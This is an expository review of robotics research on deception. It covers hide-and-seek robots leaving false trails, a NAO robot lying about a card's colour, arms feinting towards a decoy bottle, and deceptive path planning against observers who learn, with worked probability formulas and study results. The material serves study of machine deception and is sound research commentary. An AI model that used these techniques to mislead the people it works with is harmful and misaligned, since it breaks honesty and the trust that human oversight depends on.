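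### Twenty games with real robots

For the physical version, Wagner and Arkin ran the game with the coloured markers on two Rovio robots with webcams. The hider first drove to each hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The seeker did the same in separate runs, so each robot had its own table of how often each marker fell on the way to each place.

| Robot and destination | Blue falls | Red falls | Green falls |
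|---|---|---|---|
| Hider, left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hider, centre | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hider, right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Seeker, left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Seeker, centre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Seeker, right | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In each game, the hider chose its hiding place at random and left a false marker pattern on the way. The seeker calculated the most probable location from its own table and searched there.

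The hider escaped in 15 of the 20 games. If it had left no clue and the seeker had guessed, the hider would have escaped two-thirds of the time on average, and the probability of at least 15 escapes would have been about 0.30. By this comparison, the result is weak evidence that the deception worked.

The markers fell wrongly in seven games, which included all five of the hider's losses. In two of those losses the hider missed the red marker, and in the other three an accidental hit revealed its hiding place. The hider escaped in all 13 games where the markers fell as planned. The probability of that happening by chance is $(2/3)^{13}$, or about 0.005.

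This is good evidence that the signal worked when the robot managed to produce it. It is a weaker test of the hider's reasoning, because the seeker followed a fixed rule for reading the markers, which made its response almost certain.

The hider's results can be compared not only with chance but also with those of an honest hider, one that drives straight to its hiding place. Wagner and Arkin did not run such games, but the two tables allow an estimate. If the markers fell as often as they did in the hider's practice runs, the seeker, following its rule, would find an honest hider 80% of the time on the left, always in the centre, and 81% of the time on the right. An honest hider would escape only about 13% of the time, so the false signals probably helped a great deal. The robot would also get most of that benefit by leaving no trace at all, if it could manage that.

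The physical games show even less about the value of a partner model, since only the simulation varied what the hider knew. The hider had one marker pattern for each false location, and any pattern that pointed away from its real position would have worked, so a robot with a fixed rule could have played just as well.

### What the hider represents

The hider's model of the seeker includes the seeker's possible actions, its payoffs, a rule for choosing a corridor based on evidence and, in the simulation, its sensors. This is more than the squirrel robot has. The hider represents the real situation separately from the one the seeker is meant to infer, and if it learns that the seeker can't hear, it can switch from a false sound to false tracks. Wagner and Arkin's point about tacit knowledge isn't needed here, because the program represents this information explicitly and uses it to make a choice.

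The seeker's belief is less clearly defined in the model. The paper describes the network's main variable as the hider's location in one place and as the corridor the seeker will search in another. These are equivalent only if the seeker always searches where it thinks the hider is. A seeker that believed the hider was on the left but avoided that corridor because it was dangerous would need two variables, one for the belief and one for the action.

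The statistics behind the prediction are not really about the seeker either. In the physical games, the hider builds its signals from its own practice runs and assumes that the seeker will read the markers in the same way. If only the red marker has fallen, the hider's table gives the centre a probability of

$$\frac{1.0}{0.1 + 1.0 + 0.072} \approx 0.85.$$

Wagner and Arkin print 0.94 as the hider's own expectation, although it matches the figure in the seeker's table. That figure and the hider's own both lead to a search of the centre, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the example.

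The two tables indicate the same corridor whenever at most one marker falls, and also when blue and red fall together. When red and green fall together, the hider's table indicates the right-hand corridor and the seeker's indicates the centre one. Such patterns were rare, so the hider could nearly always safely assume that the seeker's experience matched its own. The two robots were the same model and had learned on the same course. If the seeker had learned on a different course, or had been told that the hider was clumsy, this assumption could have led the hider to send a signal that revealed where it was.

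The hider also cannot represent suspicion. It can predict that the seeker will believe the hider is in the centre, but not that the seeker will suspect the hider of trying to create that belief. It does not track whether the seeker noticed the marker, what the seeker believed beforehand, or whether another source had already revealed the hiding place.

Wagner and Arkin conclude that their results link theory of mind to success in deception, both conceptually and empirically. The conceptual link is reasonable, since their algorithm selects a signal by its predicted effect on another agent's choice. The empirical link is narrower, because the experiment varied only the hider's knowledge of the seeker's sensors, and a short list of rules (if the seeker can see, leave tracks; if it can hear, make a noise) would have produced the same improvement.

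Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* presents the findings as also applying to interactions between robots and people. But no person played the seeker in either experiment, and a human seeker would be much more likely to wonder whether the hider had knocked the markers over on purpose.

### Why each game stood alone

Wagner and Arkin wanted to keep these one-shot games from becoming a contest between learning algorithms. They were also concerned that a deceiver can look good simply because its target is weak, so they used several types of seeker and did not compare their algorithm with a rival one, which might also have been weak.

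Varying the seekers only partly solves the problem. The eight types differ in what they can sense, but they all trust what they sense. A seeker that had good sensors but could doubt the evidence would have been a harder test than any of them.

The design also leaves open how long the trick would work on a seeker that learns. In all 13 games in which the markers fell as planned, the hider was not in the corridor they pointed to. A seeker that noticed this could rule out that corridor and pick one of the other two, and would find the hider half the time. The hider would then do worse than if it had left no clue, because a seeker guessing among all three corridors succeeds only a third of the time.

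The partner model can store features that would let the hider recognise the same seeker in a later game. But the algorithm has no step for recording that a signal failed, or for predicting that this seeker will give less weight to the next one.

### A later robot that lies aloud

In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner applied the same framework to spoken lies and let the partner model change with experience. A small humanoid robot called NAO looks at a playing card that a person can't see. The person guesses whether the card is red or black, and the robot then announces the colour, truthfully or not. Points depend on whether the person ends up believing the guess was right.

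In the competitive version, a robot playing for its own points lied every time the person had guessed correctly. In the cooperative version, where both players gain if the person believes the guess was right, the robot lied every time the person had guessed wrongly. This result conflicts with the earlier argument that a false signal implies a conflict of interest, because the lie raised both players' scores. The situation would also have failed the 2011 test because its correspondence was high.

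Wagner then allowed the person to challenge the announcement, with a penalty for the robot if it was caught lying. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20%, and the robot had to discover this by playing. When it learned about each person and also generalised from the colour of their clothes, it lied to the likely challengers in 25% of rounds. When it learned about each person separately, it lied to them in 50%, and when it assumed an even chance of a challenge, it lied every time. Its total scores were −160, −220 and −240 points respectively, all negative because Wagner had arranged for the person always to guess correctly.

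The test was small, with 24 rounds against four people in each condition, but the robot did better as it learned about the people it was deceiving. It learned how often someone would object. Wagner notes that the robot had no concept of a lie, and it could decide when lying was too risky without estimating what the person believed about the card.

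## A robot arm that seems to reach for the wrong bottle

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, gave a robot a way to estimate an observer's belief at every point of a movement, which Wagner's card player lacked. Two bottles stand on a table, and a robot arm reaches for one of them while the observer tries to work out which. The robot can mislead the observer only through the path its arm takes, by seeming to reach for the other bottle, called the decoy.

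### How the robot predicts the observer's guess

The method starts from an idea in developmental psychology called the principle of rational action. People who watch something move towards a goal assume that it is taking an efficient way there. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this idea into a formula for honest robots, which need to make their goals obvious to the people working beside them. The deceptive robot uses the same formula:

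$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G).$$

Here $S$ is the robot's starting position, $Q$ is its current position, and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path it has taken between them. For an arm, a "position" means the angles of all its joints. $G$ is a candidate goal, and $P(G)$ is the probability the observer assigned to it before the robot moved. $C$ is the cost of a path, and $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the costs of the lowest-cost paths to $G$ from $Q$ and from $S$. $Z$ scales the probabilities of all the goals so that they add up to 1.

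The formula compares how efficiently the robot would reach a goal by continuing from its path so far with how efficiently it would have reached that goal by going there directly. The greater the loss of efficiency, the lower the probability the formula assigns to that goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa derived this formula from Bayes' rule. They assumed that the observer considers every path possible but gives a path of cost $C$ a weight of $e^{-C}$, so higher-cost paths seem exponentially less likely. To judge a goal, the observer compares the total weight of the paths that begin with the movement seen so far and end at that goal with the total weight of all paths from the start to that goal. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so the formula uses only the lowest-cost path from each group. Dragan and colleagues calculated the cost by adding up the squared speed along the path, which makes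 a straight line the lowest-cost movement for a robot on a flat surface.

Suppose either bottle would cost 10 units to reach directly, and the observer has no initial preference. The robot wants the right-hand bottle, but it has spent 5 units moving its hand to the left. From there, the cheapest finish costs 5 at the left bottle and 7 at the right one. Reaching the left bottle this way costs 10 in all, the same as going directly, so the left bottle scores $e^{0} = 1$. Reaching the right one costs 12, two units more than necessary, so it scores $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The observer's probability for the right bottle is then

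$$\frac{0.135}{1 + 0.135} \approx 0.12.$$

The table gives the result for this position and two others the hand might have reached.

| Position of the hand | Cheapest finish, left (decoy) | Cheapest finish, right (real goal) | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | 5 | 7 | 0.12 |
| In the middle | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| To the right | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |

The 5 units already used count equally against both bottles, so they cancel out. The probability would still be 0.12 if the hand had wandered and used 50 units to reach the same place, because the observer in the model considers only where the robot started and where it is now.

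The scale a designer chooses for the costs affects how quickly the observer becomes sure. Doubling every cost in the example would lower the probability of the right bottle from 0.12 to 0.02.

### Three strategies from one formula

To be as deceptive as possible under this model, the robot chooses the path that keeps the probability of its actual goal lowest, added up over the whole movement:

$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt,$$

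where $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$. Dragan and colleagues then wrote three recognisable strategies as objectives over the same probabilities.

An exaggerating path makes the decoy as probable as possible throughout:

$$\xi_{\text{exaggerate}} = \arg\max_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{decoy}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt.$$

With only two possible goals, this is the same as the first objective, because any probability the real goal loses goes to the decoy. With three or more, the objectives can differ, because the robot could also lower the probability of its real goal by making several others seem more likely.

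A switching path points to one goal and then to the other. A schedule $\sigma(t)$ fixes which goal the robot should suggest at each moment:

$$\xi_{\text{switching}} = \arg\max_{\xi} \int P(\sigma(t) \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt.$$

Dragan and colleagues planned the arm's movement to suggest the decoy in the first and third quarters and the actual goal in the second and fourth.

An ambiguous path keeps the two probabilities as close together as it can:

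$$\xi_{\text{ambiguous}} = \arg\min_{\xi} \int \big|P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)}) - P(G_{\text{other}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\big|\,dt.$$

In the example, an exaggerating hand would stay in positions like the one in the table's first row, an ambiguous hand would stay in positions like the one in the middle row, and a switching hand would alternate between positions like those in the first and last rows.

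The first strategy exaggerates instead of heading straight for the decoy because swinging wide of the left bottle adds more to the cost of finishing at the right than to the cost of finishing at the left. If the costs are 5.5 for the left and 8.5 for the right, for instance, the probability of the right bottle drops to about 0.05. With squared speed as the cost, exaggerating further always helps. Dragan and Srinivasa proved this for the honest version of the method, in which a planner with no limit keeps bending the path further away from the wrong goal.

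The planner starts with the efficient path and bends it a little at a time in whatever direction improves the objective. This takes less than a second for the arm. The planner favours smooth curves, so it can't produce sudden turns or pauses, although both can be useful for deceiving people.

### Testing the paths on people

Dragan and colleagues first asked how people would make a robot deceive. Six members of the public and a senior animation designer drew paths for a disc on a screen, in 11 layouts with two or three possible goals. When asked for a normal path, all six members of the public drew a straight line, as the cost function predicts.

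Most of the deceptive paths (67%) used exaggeration towards another goal. In 14% of cases the path switched between goals, in 7% it went straight to the wrong goal and then on to the right one, and in about 5% it was ambiguous. Many of the exaggerated paths circled the decoy before leaving it, which some people called "hovering". The animator's disc first lined up with the decoy, then moved towards it and turned away at the last moment. He had also drawn an ambiguous path, but thought it less deceptive because the observer would hold the false belief for less time and with less confidence.

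The participants disagreed about speed. Most wanted the robot to dart to its goal at the end, before anyone could react. Others thought that fast movement looks purposeful and that a slow robot would seem unsure where it was going. The model doesn't account for speed, because its observer considers only the robot's position.

The second study tested whether such paths mislead viewers. Of 240 people recruited online, 234 passed an attention check. Each watched one clip of the disc following the model's exaggerating path, the animator's, a participant's hovering path or a straight line to the real goal. The clip stopped early, midway or late, and the viewer guessed the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. All three deceptive paths produced significantly more wrong guesses than the straight line ($p < 0.0001$).

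The model's path deceived viewers about as well as the animator's overall, but it revealed the real goal sooner. In the late clip, 65% of viewers picked the real goal, because a smooth curve has to start turning back early. The hovering path, drawn by someone with no training in animation, fooled people for longest. The animator's path was weaker early on. It lined up with the decoy to make the false goal clear, but viewers at first read the movement as a turn towards the real one.

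In the third study, 313 people saw clips of the exaggerating, switching or ambiguous path, stopped at one of six points. The ranking partly matched the model. Exaggeration deceived people most, as predicted, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant ($p < 0.0001$). Over time, the rate of correct guesses fell for the exaggerating path, rose and fell for the switching path, and stayed closer to half for the ambiguous path.

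Exaggerating and ambiguous paths deceived more people than the model predicted, and the switching path deceived fewer. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the choice of stopping points may explain the result for switching. The viewers' comments suggest another reason. Some judged by the disc's last movement, and others by which side it had spent more time on. Both methods use the path's history, which the model's observer ignores.

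The most interesting failure came from the ambiguous path, on which the disc moved straight up the middle. The model gives each goal a probability of about one half, so viewers should have been unsure. Many were, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other.

This bears on whether hiding the truth counts as deception. By Dragan and colleagues' definition, a movement is deceptive if it convinces the observer that the robot isn't heading for its real goal. A perfectly ambiguous path would only leave the observer undecided, like the route through Paris. In practice, people who wanted an answer inferred a goal from the movement, and those who inferred the wrong one held a false belief that the robot had neither predicted nor intended. Having to choose between two goals may have encouraged this, but it doesn't explain their high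 confidence.

### The arm, and people's own arms

For the fourth study, Dragan and colleagues applied the planner to the seven-jointed right arm of a two-armed robot. They recruited 120 people online and showed each one either an exaggerated or an efficient reach, stopped partway at one of three points. The exaggerated reach again caused far more wrong guesses ($p < 0.0001$).

The explanations people gave are better evidence for the model than their guesses. Many of those who were fooled reasoned about efficiency, as the principle of rational action predicts. One commented that the first movement to the left would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. When the arm then swung towards the real goal, some people explained that movement away, for example as an adjustment of the hand's angle.

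A few people guessed correctly from the beginning, but for bad reasons. One misunderstood how the arm works and thought it had moved forward so that it could swing round to the bottle. These observers assumed that the robot was being efficient, but they had a different idea of what was efficient for it.

Finally, a motion-capture system recorded six people reaching deceptively for objects on a real table. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object and changed course just before touching it, much as the robot had. One lined up a hand with the wrong object first, and one misled mostly with the torso, which the robot's model left out. The last person moved towards the wrong object in an ordinary way, explaining that an exaggerated movement in a game would make the opponent suspicious, a reason that the model can't express.

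In the model, more exaggeration is always better, but an opponent who knows that people sometimes bluff can become suspicious of a movement that is too convincing. That suspicion is a second-order consideration, about what the opponent thinks the player is trying to make them think.

### From arms to routes

The same reasoning applies to a vehicle choosing a route across a map. Goal recognition means inferring which of several goals an agent is pursuing from part of its behaviour, and a deceptive route-planner chooses a route that makes an observer's inference uncertain or wrong. Masters and Sardina give an example in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), in which a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn where to send an assassin.

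Their observer scores each goal by a cost difference. If $s$ is the start, $n$ the present location and $\text{opt}(x, y)$ the cost of the cheapest route from $x$ to $y$, the difference for a goal $g$ is

$$\text{opt}(n, g) - \text{opt}(s, g),$$

and the goal with the lowest difference is the most probable. This is what remains of Dragan and colleagues' formula once the cost of the path so far has cancelled out. Masters and Sardina draw a practical conclusion from the missing history: a planner can work out the probability of every goal at every point on the map before the journey starts.

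They call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal at that point, and deceptive otherwise. Since the vehicle must reach its goal, every route has a last deceptive point, after which the observer's best guess stays correct. The planner tries to put this point as close to the goal as possible.

How close it can get depends on the map. Let $a$ be the cost from the start to the real goal, $b$ the cost from the start to a decoy, and $c$ the cost between the two goals. Somewhere on the way from the real goal to the decoy, the two are equally probable. If that tipping point lies at a distance $\beta$ from the real goal, it lies at $c - \beta$ from the decoy. Setting the two cost differences equal gives

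$$\beta - a = (c - \beta) - b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2}.$$

Inside this radius, the decoy can no longer look as likely as the real goal. Suppose the real goal and the decoy are each 10 units from the start and 6 from each other. Then $\beta$ is 3, so the vehicle can make 7 of the 10 units of progress toward its goal before that goal becomes the observer's best guess. If the decoy were still 6 units from the real goal but 12 from the start, the radius would fall to 2. If it were only 8 from the start, the radius would rise to 4. A good decoy is close to the real goal but further from the start. If it lies directly beyond the real goal on the same road, the radius is zero and the vehicle can deceive the observer until it stops.

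Masters and Sardina compared the shortest route with four deceptive ones on 50 problems from computer-game maps. The table gives each route's average length and how often it was deceptive at each of three points before the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
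| Directly to the tipping point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but favouring the decoy on the way | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Via the tipping point, avoiding every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last route was deceptive at every point tested and only 15% longer than the shortest one, while visiting the decoy first made the route 74% longer. Deception doesn't require a long detour if the planner knows exactly how the observer reasons. In this test, though, the observer was a program built on the same cost-based principle as the planner, so the perfect scores confirm the mathematics but are little evidence that the route would deceive people.

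The first row shows that a route can meet this definition without any intention to mislead or any prediction about the observer. More than three-quarters of the shortest routes counted as deceptive early on, simply because the observer couldn't yet tell where they led.

Masters and Sardina also point out that a person who sees a vehicle reach the decoy and keep going will conclude at once that the decoy wasn't the goal. Their program, however, doesn't take the earlier visit into account, so it remains deceived until the tipping point.

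### Hiding the destination from people who expect a trick

Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method, which guides the driver through Paris, works with any task where the agent has learned how good each action is for each possible goal. For each goal, it adds up how much worse each action so far was than the best one available. If future rewards are not discounted, the terms of this sum cancel in pairs and leave the same score as before, based on the start and the current position.

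The agent then picks the action that leaves the observer most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the probabilities. It considers only actions that bring it closer to its real goal. It also drops any decoy if an action would move it farther from that decoy, because otherwise it zigzags to try to keep implausible decoys in play.

The ambiguity method had a modest effect on a goal-recognition program. On honest journeys, the program gave the real destination an average of 24 percentage points more probability than its nearest rival. The ambiguity method reduced that lead to 16 points. A second method, which mixes in deliberately irrational moves, reduced it to about 1 point at its strongest setting, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

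Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people recruited online, and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each person judged 38 partial routes, which stopped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way along. Overall, people found it harder to identify the destination from the deceptive routes, and these routes worked better with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations, people who had seen three-quarters of the route were less than 3 percentage points better at identifying the ambiguous agent's destination than the honest agent's. Liu and colleagues attributed this difference mostly to noise.

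The warning seems to have affected how people read the honest agent. Early in its journeys, they tended to rate a wrong destination as more likely than the real one, presumably because they mistook its direct approach for a feint. The program never made this mistake. A suspicious observer can therefore form a false belief about a robot that is hiding nothing, and a robot that models only trusting observers could not foresee this.

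### Does the robot need the formula?

A robot can go to the decoy first without estimating anyone's beliefs. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) compared this rule with two planners that do estimate beliefs, one by Dragan and colleagues and one of their own. Their planner searches all possible strategies for the best one, while Dragan's makes small improvements to an ordinary path and can get stuck on a path that isn't the best one.

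In the first test, 320 people recruited online each saw part of a route through a grid with walls and two goals. Savas and colleagues' planner caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as Dragan's planner, whose route made its goal clear after the first quarter. But the simple rule also did significantly better than Dragan's planner and the shortest route ($p < 0.001$), so in this layout a robot that knew nothing about observers could have deceived people very well.

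The second test had four goals and 240 participants. The decoy nearest to the real goal was on the shortest route to it, so a robot following the rule effectively moved as an honest robot would. Savas and colleagues' planner, which calculates how each step would change the probabilities an observer assigns to the goals, deceived significantly more people than the rule did. Judged by people's first guesses, it did not do significantly better than Dragan's planner. But when people also named their second most likely goal, far more of them included the real goal in their two choices with Dragan's planner than with Savas and colleagues'.

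This is the most direct evidence in these studies that predicting an observer's inference helps a robot deceive. When the layout doesn't suit a fixed trick, a robot that makes these predictions can find another. The comparison is a little unfair to Masters and Sardina because their formula for $\beta$ accounts for the decoy's distance from the start. For a decoy that lies on the way, $b = a - c$ and the radius is $c$, the worst possible value for a decoy at that distance. A robot that used the full formula might have chosen a better decoy.

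A planner of this kind can also balance deception against a deadline. In a simulation of Manhattan traffic, Savas and colleagues required the vehicle to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. The vehicle drove straight to its goal when it had 30 minutes, but when it had 40, it crossed to the other side of the road network and headed for the decoy first.

### What the robot represents

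The robot models the observer as assigning a probability to each goal and updating it as the arm moves. This improves in one respect on Wagner and Arkin's hider, whose model did not separate where the seeker thought the hider was from where the seeker would search. The arm's model represents the observer's belief separately, and the robot can predict how that belief will change from moment to moment.

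In other respects the arm has less information than the hider did. It has no description of the observer's senses, actions or payoffs. It models what the observer will conclude but not what the observer will do in response. It assumes that the observer sees the whole movement and considers the same list of goals.

It also assumes that the observer is rational, trusting and unchanging. Masters and Sardina acknowledge the first two assumptions and consider them reasonable for a first encounter. Dragan and colleagues' online results support this, since many viewers took the exaggerated movement at face value. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption of trust by treating the observer as a player in a game who allows for deception. But trust is still a common assumption. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example,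 the observer passively expects every agent to take the best path.

The assumption that the observer never changes is harmless in a single encounter but causes problems over several. Dragan and colleagues found this when they showed the same people one deceptive path after another. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with route-planners that face a program that can learn.

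### When the observer expects a different path

The assumption of rationality can fail even in a first encounter with a trusting observer. "Rational" here means efficient by the robot's own cost function, and the observer may judge efficiency by a different one.

In the earlier example, the robot's hand has moved to the left. The robot calculates a cost of 5 for finishing at the left bottle and 7 for finishing at the right one, so it expects the observer to give its real goal, the right bottle, a probability of 0.12. But suppose the observer thinks that an arm like this has to swing out to the left before it can reach the right bottle. For this observer, the same position might be on the lowest-cost path to the right bottle and off the lowest-cost path to the left one, which would reverse the two costs. The observer would then give the real goal a probability of 0.88, so the movement the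 robot chose to hide its goal would reveal it.

The observer might instead agree about which paths are efficient but not expect the robot to be very good at finding them. Savas and colleagues represent this by dividing the costs by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$, the two-unit difference in the example shrinks to 0.2, and the real goal's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.45. As $\alpha$ grows further, every movement comes to fit every goal equally well, so the robot can't mislead the observer. In their simulations, a planner set up for such an observer took the shortest path instead of a deceptive one.

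People's expectations of how a robot arm will move differ from the robot's cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa asked people to imagine how a disc, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB would reach for an object, and then to rate two actual movements. The lower-cost path was closer to what people had imagined for the disc and the person, but not for HERB. In follow-up interviews, five people described five different paths, each for a different reason. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, another thought the arm would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

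Practice narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to pick out HERB's real movement from three recordings. They chose correctly 62% of the time at first, and 77% after watching 13 examples. When a different cost function made the arm use its shoulder more and its wrist less, a new group's accuracy rose from 34%, about what guessing would give, to 48%. Showing people up to 29 examples didn't improve on this.

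Such disagreements presumably weaken the arm's deception, although nobody in these studies measured an observer's cost function and then tried to deceive that same person. The success of the fourth study suggests that, with two bottles on a table, most people's expectations were close enough to the robot's model for the deception to work. Errors in the modeled costs do no harm as long as the decoy still looks like the lower-cost endpoint to the observer.

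A very exaggerated movement may also lead the observer to think that the robot is heading for none of the goals on its list. Dragan and Srinivasa found this with honest exaggeration, in a test with 90 people. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal. The formula cannot predict that answer, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the goals it was given. The robot would not detect the mistake during the reach either, because it plans the whole path in advance and gets no information about the person watching.

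## Fooling the same observer again and again

The exaggerated reach works on an observer who assumes the arm will take the bottle it seems to be reaching for. The observer may drop that assumption by the second encounter, after seeing which bottle the arm actually took.

Suppose a robot has two possible goals, and the observer considers them equally likely. The robot makes three movements towards the decoy before the observer has to guess. An honest robot would be three times as likely to make each movement if the decoy were its real goal. Together the three movements favour the decoy by $3^3$, or 27, to 1, so an observer who was certain of the robot's honesty would give the decoy a probability of 27/28, or about 0.96.

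This observer isn't quite certain, and allows a 5% chance that the robot always feints, meaning that it moves just as an honest robot with the other goal would. If the robot does always feint, the same movements favour its real goal by 27 to 1, which leaves the decoy with 1/28. With $f$ as the probability that the robot always feints, the observer's belief in the decoy is

$$b = (1-f)\,\frac{27}{28} + f\,\frac{1}{28}.$$

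At $f = 0.05$, this gives a belief of 0.92. The robot then goes to its real goal in full view. A robot that always feints is 27 times as likely as an honest one to end up there after those movements, so the odds that it always feints rise from 1:19 to 27:19. $f$ is now 27/46, or 0.59, and the same feint produces a belief of 0.42. After a second such encounter, the odds are 729:19 and the belief falls to 0.06. The last column repeats the calculation for a robot that makes one misleading movement per encounter instead of three.

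| Encounter | Chance that the robot always feints | Belief in the decoy, three movements | Belief in the decoy, one movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

(The second column applies to the three-movement feint. With one movement, suspicion grows more slowly.)

By the third encounter, the strong feint leads the observer to give the real goal a probability of 0.94, so the robot would do better to give no clue at all. The weak feint is less convincing at first, but it keeps the observer thinking the decoy is more likely for three encounters instead of one. Once the observer sees the real goal, a movement that strongly suggested the decoy counts against the robot more than a weaker one does.

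The observer can learn whether the robot is honest only by seeing where it ends up, because an honest robot going left and a feinting robot going right look the same as they move. If the observer never found out the real goal, its belief in the decoy would stay at 0.92 indefinitely. A more trusting observer, who at first allowed only one chance in a thousand that the robot always feints, would still lean towards the decoy in the third encounter, at 0.57, but would give it only 0.08 in the fourth.

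An observer can learn to see through the robot's motion without suspecting a trick. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play against the real arm, trying to grab its target bottle before it did. After one deceptive reach, seven thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Three others blamed the arm's mechanics, and one of them thought it had to stretch out in that direction. But someone who believes that the arm must swing left to reach the right-hand bottle will also expect it to go for the right-hand bottle the next time it swings left.

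### Lying half the time

In their last study, Dragan and colleagues tested repeated deception. They recruited 60 people online, of whom 51 passed an attention check, and showed each person six encounters with the disc in different layouts. Each clip paused at the midpoint for the person to guess the goal, then played to the end. One group saw only exaggerating paths and another only ambiguous ones. The third group saw a mixture derived from a simple game in which the robot can point to its real goal or to the decoy, and the person can trust or distrust it.

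| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
| Person distrusts | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

If the robot lies with probability $q$, a person who trusts it earns $(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$ points on average, and a person who distrusts it earns $2q - 1$. Someone who knew $q$ would trust or distrust the robot, whichever earned more, so the robot would lose $|1-2q|$ points per encounter. It can avoid this loss only by lying exactly half the time.

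This solution works by making the signal worthless. If the two goals start out equally likely and the robot points left, then

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{points left}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12,$$

which is what the observer believed before the robot moved. An observer who has fully adapted to such a robot is no longer misled, only uncertain. Sobel counts some bluffs as deception even when the other side knows how often they occur, but this case fails his test too, because an honest movement would also have left the observer at one half.

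Dragan and colleagues had the robot lie in the first encounter, when nobody would expect it, and then choose at random whether to lie. It lied again in the second, fourth and sixth encounters and told the truth in the third and fifth.

In the first encounter, the mixture was the same as the exaggerating path, and both fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40% of people. By the sixth, the exaggerating path had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous path caused significantly more wrong guesses than it did ($p < 0.01$). Over all six encounters, the ambiguous path fooled people about half the time, which was not significantly different from the exaggerating path, so people adapted more slowly than the observer in the calculation. The mixture caused significantly more wrong guesses than either.

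The game's solution can't explain the mixture's success. A robot that lies at random half the time causes wrong guesses half the time on average, whatever the observer does. This robot lied in four of six encounters, so a person who always trusted it would have been wrong 67% of the time, compared with 33% for a person who always distrusted it. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence, so the result also depends on one lucky draw.

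The study does show that occasional honesty preserves trust. People in the third group still tended to believe the robot in the sixth encounter, although it had lied in three of the previous five. Dragan and colleagues expected this advantage to fade. They thought that after many more encounters, about half the people would trust the robot, and mixing honesty with lies would do no better than the ambiguous path.

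### Twenty encounters without a model of the observer

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications*, objected that six fixed paths were too few to test this, and that a guess at the midpoint has an even chance of being right anyway. They showed each of 60 people 20 encounters with a simulated mobile robot and two targets. During each encounter, the person moved a slider between 0 (the left target) and 1 (the right target).

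Ayub and colleagues' robot chose among an exaggerating, a switching, an ambiguous and a direct path. Each deceptive path also had a version that turned to the other target at the last moment. The direct path was honest but began like the exaggerating one, so the researchers expected people who had seen the exaggerating path to distrust it.

For half of the participants, the robot picked each of the four paths with equal probability every time. For the other half, it used an adaptive rule that halved a path's probability after each use and shared the amount removed among the paths it had used less. This kept the four in nearly equal use without a fixed order that people could learn. In trial runs of 20 encounters, the entropy of the robot's choices was 1.98 bits with the adaptive rule and 1.79 bits with purely random choice, out of a possible 2.

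Ayub and colleagues measured error as the slider's average distance from the real target, leaving out the first and last 5% of each encounter. The two groups did about equally badly in the first four encounters. After that, error fell in the random group but not in the adaptive group, and the difference was significant.

A person who leaves the slider in the middle, where it starts, or chooses sides at random gets an error of 0.5. In the adaptive group, the average error was 0.57 in the first encounter, significantly above 0.5. In the other 19 encounters it was between 0.47 and 0.54 and never differed significantly from 0.5. Ayub and colleagues count uncertainty as deception, so they concluded that the robot kept deceiving people. If deception means giving people a false belief, the averages support this conclusion only for the first encounter. Individual people may still have been confidently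 wrong in one encounter and right in the next, which would not show in an average.

The adaptive robot's rule used only its own past choices, and it kept no record of people's guesses. After 20 encounters, people still guessed no better than chance, even though everyone in the adaptive group said the robot's movements were intentional and their average trust rating was 2.2 out of 7. With two targets, then, a robot can hide its goal from the same observer for a long time by remembering its own behaviour, without modelling the observer.

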